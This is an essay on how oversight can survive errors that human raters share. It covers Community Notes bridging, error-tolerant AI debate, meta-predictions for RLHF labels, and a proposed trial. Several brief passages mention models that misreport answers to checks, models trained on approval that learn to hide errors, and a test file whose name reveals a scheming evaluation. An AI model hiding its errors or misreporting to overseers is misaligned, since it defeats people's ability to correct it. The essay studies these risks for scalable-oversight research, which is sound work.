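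Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is designed to get reliable verdicts without experts. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, X published notes that a large enough majority found helpful. In February 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

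The algorithm predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's general generosity, fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone, placing people who rate notes similarly close together on the viewpoint scale. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several further tests.

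Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1, and μ and iᵤ add up to 0.4 for everyone. Ignoring some adjustments in the real algorithm, three notes would fare as follows:

| Note | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the ten | Overall average | iₙ | fₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.40 | No |
| True, and convincing to both sides | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |
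| False, and convincing to both sides | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

A majority vote would publish all three notes. The bridging algorithm rejects the partisan note, even though 90% of the pool is on its side, because viewpoint explains most of its support. This removes errors that only one faction makes. But the algorithm cannot distinguish the false note from the true one, because both sides respond to the two notes in the same way. If Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to think that Philadelphia is the capital, the 15% on each side who know better only lower the average to 0.85.

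The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. Laprevotte calculates that this is equivalent to adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note, so a note that would otherwise score 0.45 needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40.

### What evaluations of Community Notes found

Published notes seem to be fairly accurate, though the evidence that bridging made them so is weak. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared notes from before and after the switch to bridging and found that the estimated viewpoints of raters and notes became less polarised. Ten independent evaluators also scored 80 notes from after the switch higher than 80 from before (averages of 28.8 and 15.5),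 but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155).

There is also some evidence of errors that all sides make. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used AI judges to re-examine health notes that raters had found helpful. The judges checked in turn whether a note's evidence was relevant, whether the note represented its sources correctly and whether it helped the reader. Only 73% of the notes passed all three tests. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, a habit unrelated to politics. Some of the remaining 27% may have been accurate but unhelpful, and the AI judges also make mistakes, so that figure is not an error rate.

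The algorithm also recognises only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second scale of viewpoints improved its predictions. The first scale matches left and right in politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But an organiser who copies this method should first ask which division matters for the errors in question, because people on the left and right may distrust the same medical evidence.

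Bridging leaves most items without a verdict. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Andreou and Sirivianos compared ten topics and found publication rates ranging from 27% for notes about scams to about 6% for notes about Israel and Gaza. The method is also open to manipulation. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which a coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could completely suppress helpful notes that it targeted.

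An informed minority may also conform to the majority or have little influence. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that after X began to judge contributors by their agreement with the consensus, those in the minority increasingly rated notes as the majority did. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more weight to raters whose ratings reflect quality and not just ideology. Under this proposal, an expert who spots a flaw that most people miss gains influence only if later raters come to agree.

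Community Notes draws on outside evidence when its volunteers cite it. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of the notes that raters judged helpful and 1% of those they judged unhelpful.

### A debate that tolerates some wrong answers

In an AI debate, one model, Alice, defends a claim that is too complex for a person to judge, and another, Bob, attacks it. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. The organiser needs only a few human answers, but a shared misconception can make those answers wrong.

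*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a way for debate to survive some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Bob may then reject the human answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace them with whatever he likes. If Alice's claim is false and only human errors support it, Bob can use his rejections to correct them. If her claim is true, she needs an argument that survives any allowed set of rejections. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

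Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can reject up to ten answers. He can defeat an argument that needs "yes" answers to all five of its questions by changing one of them. He can't defeat an argument that needs a majority of 99 answers if people say "yes" to 60, because he would have to change 11. But if a misconception affects 30 of the 1,000 questions, Irving's assumption is false. Bob can correct only ten of the wrong answers, so Alice may win with a false claim.

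The organiser also has to decide which questions to count. One option is the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive. People might be wrong on only 1% of those, but trained debaters could learn to ask almost exclusively about that 1%. The other option is the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters actually ask people. The organiser can observe these questions but must still assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

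Bob's full list of rejections would be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes using a saved copy of Bob to represent it:

1. After the debaters receive the claim, the organiser saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
2. To find out whether Bob rejects the answer to a question, the organiser asks Cliff, then resets him so that he remembers nothing. Cliff therefore cannot change his policy as the debate develops.
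3. The organiser puts randomly chosen questions to Cliff to check that he does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may replace an answer only if Cliff rejects it.

The weakness is that Cliff must work out before the debate which answers will need rejecting. Irving would like to build Cliff's policy during the debate, but does not know how, because different branches of an argument can depend on the same questions.

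### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose ε, since measuring how often people are wrong requires correct answers, which are unavailable for many important questions. Irving replies that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes produce better answers to compare with the ordinary ones. The comparison gives some idea of ε if the organiser knows the distribution of questions, but that is hard to know. Otherwise, he suggests raising ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lowering it slightly. He admits that this method chooses ε for practicality, not safety.

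Wei Dai also doubts that many true claims have arguments that would survive Bob's rejections. He imagines a debate about one computer program, with a judge who always knows whether a given program will eventually stop. The judge's answers about that program and related ones are a tiny fraction of all the answers the judge could give, so Bob can reject all of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the judge. The same could happen with a rare disease, because the questions anyone might ask about it make up far less than 1% of the questions people can answer. Irving's reply does not address this objection.

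### Later protocols

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, avoid the problem of the rare disease by counting only the questions used in one particular computation. They also replace the two debaters with a single model, which reports a result and the human answers behind it. If changing up to a fraction ε of these answers would not alter the correct result, a model that reports a false result must have misreported more than that fraction. The organiser can therefore put a random sample of the questions to people and compare their answers with the reported ones. When ε is 1%, a sample of about 300 questions gives a 95% chance of finding a misreported answer, by the same arithmetic as for an audit.

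*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by returning the model to a saved state before each question, much as Irving resets Cliff. In a small experiment, checking a computation took about 76 queries, while running it in full took up to 67 million. The queries went to an image classifier, so the experiment did not test human error.

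These checks show whether the model has reported people's answers correctly, but not whether the answers are true. For that, people must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of the computation's questions, which is unlikely if the questions are all about a subject they misunderstand. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people, which reduces random mistakes but not shared ones.

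Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep both debaters but make Alice lose if small errors could overturn her argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds do and the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by picking one of her supporting papers at random. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support it, a single mistake would change the outcome, so she loses immediately. A person still answers the last question, and Li and colleagues treat that answer as correct.

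### Costs, assumptions and missed errors

| Method | Cost | What it assumes | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items and expert checks | Expert time for each item, with about 300 clean checks needed to show an error rate below 1% | The experts do not share the misconception | Mistakes the experts also make, and rare ones absent from the sample |
| Agreement between people who usually disagree | No experts, but dozens of ratings per item, and most items get no verdict | The raters' past disagreements reflect the division that causes the errors | Mistakes common to all sides |
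| Error-tolerant debate | Two capable, trained models and a few human answers per claim | People are wrong on at most a known, small fraction of questions | Misconceptions that affect more questions than this |

Expert checks have the strongest evidence behind them, since Irving's debate protocol is still a theoretical proposal and bridging cannot catch a mistake that everyone shares. They can also test the other methods. An organiser who uses bridging can ask experts to check a random sample of the verdicts that both sides support. For debate, experts can answer a sample of the questions that the debaters put to ordinary people, which gives an estimate of ε for those questions. A few hundred checks are enough for either purpose, provided the experts know something the raters do not.

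## Applying the methods to human feedback on frontier models

Expert checks can reveal that raters share an error, but a developer who trains a model on human feedback also needs better labels for the comparisons that no expert checks. Meta-predictions might supply some of these labels. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this with preference raters, so the case for it depends on how the methods have worked elsewhere and how preference labelling works now.

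### A feedback procedure

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers and pays four raters to judge each pair, which makes 40,000 judgments. The procedure below adds a closer study of 200 pairs.

| Step | Choice | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose pairs | 100 at random, 100 on subjects where raters probably share a misconception | Time from someone who knows the subjects and the usual mistakes |
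| Ask | A vote and a meta-prediction from 54 raters per pair, 50 of them new | 10,000 judgments (25% more) and 10,800 predictions |
| Aggregate | Reverse a majority only if the gap between votes and predictions is too large to be chance | Almost no money, but some pairs stay undecided |
| Audit | Experts check 100 of the 200 verdicts | 50 hours, if each check takes half an hour |
| Correct the reward model | Estimate the raters' bias from the sample and remove it from all pairs | Another round of training, and a risk of removing a preference that was right |

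The random half of the sample shows how often the majority is wrong overall. The other half covers the subjects where the surprisingly popular rule is most likely to help, since the rule does more harm than good where majorities are usually right. The developer also needs gold items that can fool people. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI collected misleading answers that were clearly wrong but took readers a long time to see through.

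Raters should say which answer is more accurate, not which they like better, and then predict how the other raters will vote. They should do both before any discussion, which would give them all the same clues. The developer can pay a small bonus for accurate predictions and doesn't need an answer key, because it can check them against the actual votes. The bonus should ignore the rater's own vote, which makes up 5% of the total in a pool of 20. Mytsyk and colleagues note that Prelec's original paper includes a small-group version of the truth serum with a similar exclusion.

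In the audit, experts should check the verdicts the rule reversed, to see whether it corrected errors or created them, and also the verdicts it left unchanged, to see how many errors it missed.

The last step is the hardest, because new labels for 200 pairs out of 10,000 would barely change the reward model. Collecting more votes isn't enough either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that even reward models trained on every rater's label scored one answer above the other by as wide a margin when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. The developer therefore has to model the raters' bias. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true values or preferences.

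If the raters favour confident answers, for example, the developer could model the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B as

1/(1 + e^−(d + bc))

Here d is the difference in quality, b is the strength of the bias, and c is 1 if only A sounds confident, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If raters choose the confident answer 65% of the time when both are equally accurate, b is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The developer estimates b from the sampled pairs, where the better answer is known, and then trains the language model on d alone. But confidence sometimes makes an answer better, and this correction would remove the credit for that too.

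The new reward model should then be tested on gold items to confirm that it is better, because the usual metrics may not show it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people failed to notice when researchers swapped the preferences they had stated. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in standard evaluation metrics.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed. Answer A confidently recommends tilting the head back, a common mistake. Answer B correctly recommends leaning forward, but sounds less sure. Of 20 raters, 13 choose A and predict, on average, that 85% of raters will choose A. The other seven choose B and predict, on average, that 65% will choose A.

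The average prediction for A is (13 × 85% + 7 × 65%)/20, or 78%. A actually gets 65%, which is 13 points less than predicted, so the rule picks B.

With only 20 raters, this could be luck. The standard error of the vote share, meaning its typical variation by chance, is √(0.65 × 0.35/20), or 10.7 points. The gap is therefore only 1.2 standard errors. If 78% of all raters really preferred A, a random 20 would include 13 or fewer of them about 13% of the time. For a gap of two standard errors, a common threshold, the developer needs

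4 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.13² = 54 raters

This treats the average prediction as fixed. A gap of 5 points would take 364 raters.

Published pipelines collect far fewer labels per comparison. OpenAI had about 40 contractors label data for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, but to save money it had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). MultiPref, a public dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four labels per comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five labels for each of its 40,476 comparisons.

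Leading developers may do things differently now. Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls collecting human feedback data one of the most opaque parts of the process. It estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks.

Some pipelines also discard the people the rule depends on. Wang and colleagues keep only the three labels that agree most. If three of five raters prefer the bad nosebleed advice and two prefer the good advice, the two labels for the good advice are dropped and the dataset records a clear preference for the bad advice. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between raters but attribute it partly to this filtering. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI tended to reject applicants for the InstructGPT work who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the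 time. This keeps out careless raters, but where the researchers hold a misconception, it also counts against applicants who know better.

### Why a sample suits the method better

Putting 54 raters on all 10,000 pairs would take 540,000 judgments, more than 13 times the original number. Having several raters judge only a sample takes fewer judgments, and OpenAI has already checked its labellers this way. In its work on self-critiquing models, it generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labellers each.

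A sample also lets the developer combine weak evidence from similar pairs. A 13-point gap among 20 raters is weak evidence on its own, but if the vote share for confident answers averaged 13 points below what raters predicted over 50 such pairs, the gap would be more than eight standard errors, provided the votes were independent. That could be enough to estimate a bias in the reward model even if most individual pairs remained doubtful. But if raters overestimate how much other people like confident answers, averaging over more pairs will not remove the error, so the developer still needs gold items to confirm the bias.

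Developers could also get more information from each rater. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, point out that many open projects ask how strongly raters prefer an answer, then reduce the replies to two or three categories before averaging them. The researchers trained a neural network to use one group's graded answers to predict how another group would answer. The data came from 39 people in Thailand, who answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes.

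With two-option answers, the network barely improved on averaging. With five-point answers, it needed 29% fewer people than averaging did to estimate the share on each side equally well. In an example with 10,000 items and 20 raters each, Kagrecha and colleagues calculate that this would cut the number of scores from 200,000 to 160,000, including those needed to train the network. The same 29% reduction would bring 54 raters down to 38. However, the network predicts what a larger crowd would say, so it would reproduce a shared misconception with fewer raters.

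### How training concentrates errors where raters miss them

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines plans to have AI agents do research on AI safety. It argues that training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument applies to any work that people systematically misjudge.

Suppose a language model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. Ninety are ordinary errors, and raters catch 80% of them. The other ten are in the raters' shared blind spot, and raters catch 10% of those. Each round of training removes the kinds of error that raters catch.

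| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 90 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Errors in the blind spot | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| All errors | 100 | 27 | 11.7 |
| Errors that raters catch | 73 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of errors that raters catch | 73% | 57% | 32% |

The model has improved a great deal, but the raters now miss two thirds of its errors. The results of real training can be worse, since the models Wen and colleagues trained also learned to make their errors harder to notice.

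Gold items made from an older model's answers will make raters look more reliable than they are. Lambert explains that developers prefer to collect preferences on answers from the model they are currently training, and that the data arrives in weekly batches. A developer can draw a new sample from each batch to make new gold items.

Training would also push the model to exploit any errors left in the corrected reward model. If the surprisingly popular rule supplies the corrections, those errors will include any that nobody in the pool recognises. They may also include false corrections, which are wrong answers that the rule selects because the people who believe them know that most others disagree.

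Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file *scheming_test.py*, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Even a rater who spots such a mistake may have no idea how many others will, because the error and its cause are unfamiliar, and the meta-prediction would then be close to a guess.

### When the model knows more than the raters

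In the nosebleed example, given what each side predicts, the rule rejects A only if A gets less than 81% of the vote, so at least four of the 20 raters must choose B. If each rater has a 5% chance of knowing the right answer and those who don't know it choose A, a pool of 20 will include at least four informed raters less than 2% of the time. For a question at the edge of a frontier model's knowledge, the chance that a rater knows the answer may be far below 5%.

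More raters do not solve this, because the informed share stays the same, so the developer needs evidence from outside the pool.

### Long answers and questions of taste

The rule works best on a single claim, but raters usually judge whole answers. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, an answer averages about 1,700 characters and follows about 2,600 characters of conversation. A surprising vote between two such answers doesn't show which sentence caused it or whether raters were reacting to accuracy or style. Even a correct verdict may mean only that the chosen answer is less wrong than the other.

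MultiPref has raters judge truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which helps a little. Asking 54 raters about every claim in a 20-claim answer would be expensive, because it would take 1,080 judgments. Asking only about a claim on which the two answers disagree would be cheaper, and a debate between AI models could identify an important one. But some errors are not in any single claim. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest a model is safe but all depend on the same doubtful assumption. A rater could approve every paper and still be wrong to count them as independent evidence.

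Other questions have no true answer. If 60% of raters prefer a rhyming poem but raters predicted, on average, that 70% would, the rule picks the unrhymed one. That result shows only that raters misjudged one another's taste.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* helps separate these cases by distinguishing three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide. The surprisingly popular rule suits only raters who provide evidence. If raters stand in for the designers, the developer can check their labels by asking the designers. If raters have the authority to decide, their vote is the answer, so no rule should overturn it. The annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, were told to follow their own opinions instead of an external standard.

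Some labels don't express a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness. The rule would still select an answer for those prompts, so the developer should exclude questions that people answer differently when asked twice.

### Raters who consult AI

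If 20 raters ask the same AI model about a nosebleed, their answers amount to only one piece of evidence. Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the internet but banned AI tools, and such a ban is hard to enforce when people work at home.

Official AI assistance creates the same dependence. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about an AI fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described how assistance can improve raters' average accuracy but still make them less accurate on the items the assistant gets wrong than they would be without it. An assistant's report would also change the meta-predictions, since every rater would expect the others to follow it.

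Peer-prediction payments could encourage raters to copy an AI model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in MultiPref, GPT-4's labels revealed more about a human rater's labels than two experts' labels did about each other. The correlated agreement scheme pays for this kind of relation, so a rater who copied GPT-4 could have earned more than an honest expert.

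Zhang and colleagues propose a fix in which the developer asks an AI model to judge the same pairs, groups the pairs by its verdicts and applies correlated agreement separately within each group. In a group where the AI model always chose the first answer, raters who copy it also give the same answer every time, so they score zero, like raters who approve everything without reading.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the MultiPref raters with simulated cheaters. Some of these copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. The share of each kind varied between 0 and 20%. The table shows how often a method scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is chance.

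| Method | Average | Worst tenth of trials: at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid–Skene | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Agreement only where raters differ from the AI model | 70% | 45% |
| Correlated agreement within groups | 85% | 77% |

The method reliably separated people from copiers only when the developer and the copiers used the same AI model. Raters in 2026 can choose from many models, all much stronger than the ones in the study.

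A high score also doesn't show whether a rater is right. If people share a misconception that the AI model lacks, the method can reward it as human insight, while a rater who gives the AI model's correct answers gets no reward.

### Trials with preference labellers

Zhang and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct trial of peer prediction in preference labelling. It applied the scores to real preference labels, but the cheaters were simulated and nobody was paid based on the scores, so it can't show how people would respond to being paid this way.

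Liu and colleagues recruited 90 human annotators for their experiment on hidden gold items. Annotators who got every gold item right were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than those who missed at least one. This supports using gold items in preference labelling, but the experiment did not test peer prediction.

The other work is theoretical. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, a payment scheme for people who compare pairs of answers. They want it to reward effort and honesty and to rule out equilibria in which raters answer without looking, but so far they only "hope to prove" that it does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also presents the Bayesian truth serum as relevant to human feedback, citing the original theory.

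### Where the method has the best chance

The rule is best suited to popular errors that informed people recognise as popular, such as health myths, common misunderstandings of probability and outdated programming advice. Someone who knows how to treat a nosebleed, for example, has probably seen people wrongly tilt their heads back. The rule worked on state capitals in the same situation.

Mixing specialists into the pool makes an informed minority more likely. Suppose six of the 20 raters are specialists who each have a 60% chance of knowing the answer, while the other 14 still have a 5% chance. The pool then includes at least four informed raters about 71% of the time, up from less than 2%.

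But a developer who can identify the specialists could just ask them, so meta-predictions are worth collecting only when the developer doesn't know who has the relevant knowledge. This may be common, because a degree is only a rough guide to what someone knows. For example, a cardiologist may believe a common myth about nosebleeds that a school sports coach knows is false.

The UK AI Security Institute's agenda on human supervision gives a further reason to run trials. It treats systematic human error as a problem of mechanism design, meaning the design of rules that get good results from people with limited knowledge. It assumes that a model's outputs have a true quality that could in theory be known, which the surprisingly popular rule requires. It also assumes that the model has more expertise than its raters, which is the rule's main obstacle.

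Besides confidence weighting, the agenda covers whether results improve when raters discuss their judgments, take more time, question the model or get help from weaker AI systems. It does not mention meta-predictions or peer-prediction payments, but a researcher running any of these experiments could add a meta-prediction by asking raters one extra question per judgment.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

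A decisive trial needs comparisons that are hard for raters but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge easily but other people cannot, and research problems solved after the model's training data ended. The responses being compared should come from a current model already trained on human feedback, so that their errors include those that raters tend to miss.

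The researcher could use 400 pairs, half of them a random sample of ordinary feedback work with checkable answers and half on suspected misconceptions. Three groups of raters would judge every pair, with 60 people per pair in each group:

1. Raters in the first group vote and receive a flat fee.
2. Raters in the second group vote and make meta-predictions for a flat fee.
3. Raters in the third group do the same, but the Bayesian truth serum determines part of their pay.

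This takes 72,000 judgments. At $2 each, they would cost $144,000, less than a third of the price of the small contract that Lambert describes.

The main result would be the number of wrong majorities the rule corrects and the number of right ones it overturns, reported separately for the two kinds of pair. If it corrected 40 and overturned 20, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, which would be unlikely to occur by chance. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the payment adds anything.

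The rule would have to justify its cost as well as beat a majority vote. Sixty judgments at $2 cost $120 per pair, and for many questions an expert could look up the answer for less. The rule is worth using only if it succeeds on questions where experts are scarcer or share the misconception, or if its verdicts on a sample of pairs improve the reward model on other pairs. To test the latter, the researcher would train one reward model on the majority's labels and another with the rule's corrections, then compare them on new gold items. Training a language model with each reward model and having experts look for errors that raters approved would show whether the correction still works after that training.

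If the method failed, the developer could also use the data to find out why. If hardly anyone chose the right answer on the suspected misconceptions, the pool lacked the knowledge, and neither payments nor predictions could have supplied it. If a fifth or more of the raters chose it but expected most people to agree with them, the meta-predictions caused the failure, and better instructions might help. If the rule's verdicts were right but the reward model did not improve, the developer would have to find a better way to apply the correction to pairs outside the sample.
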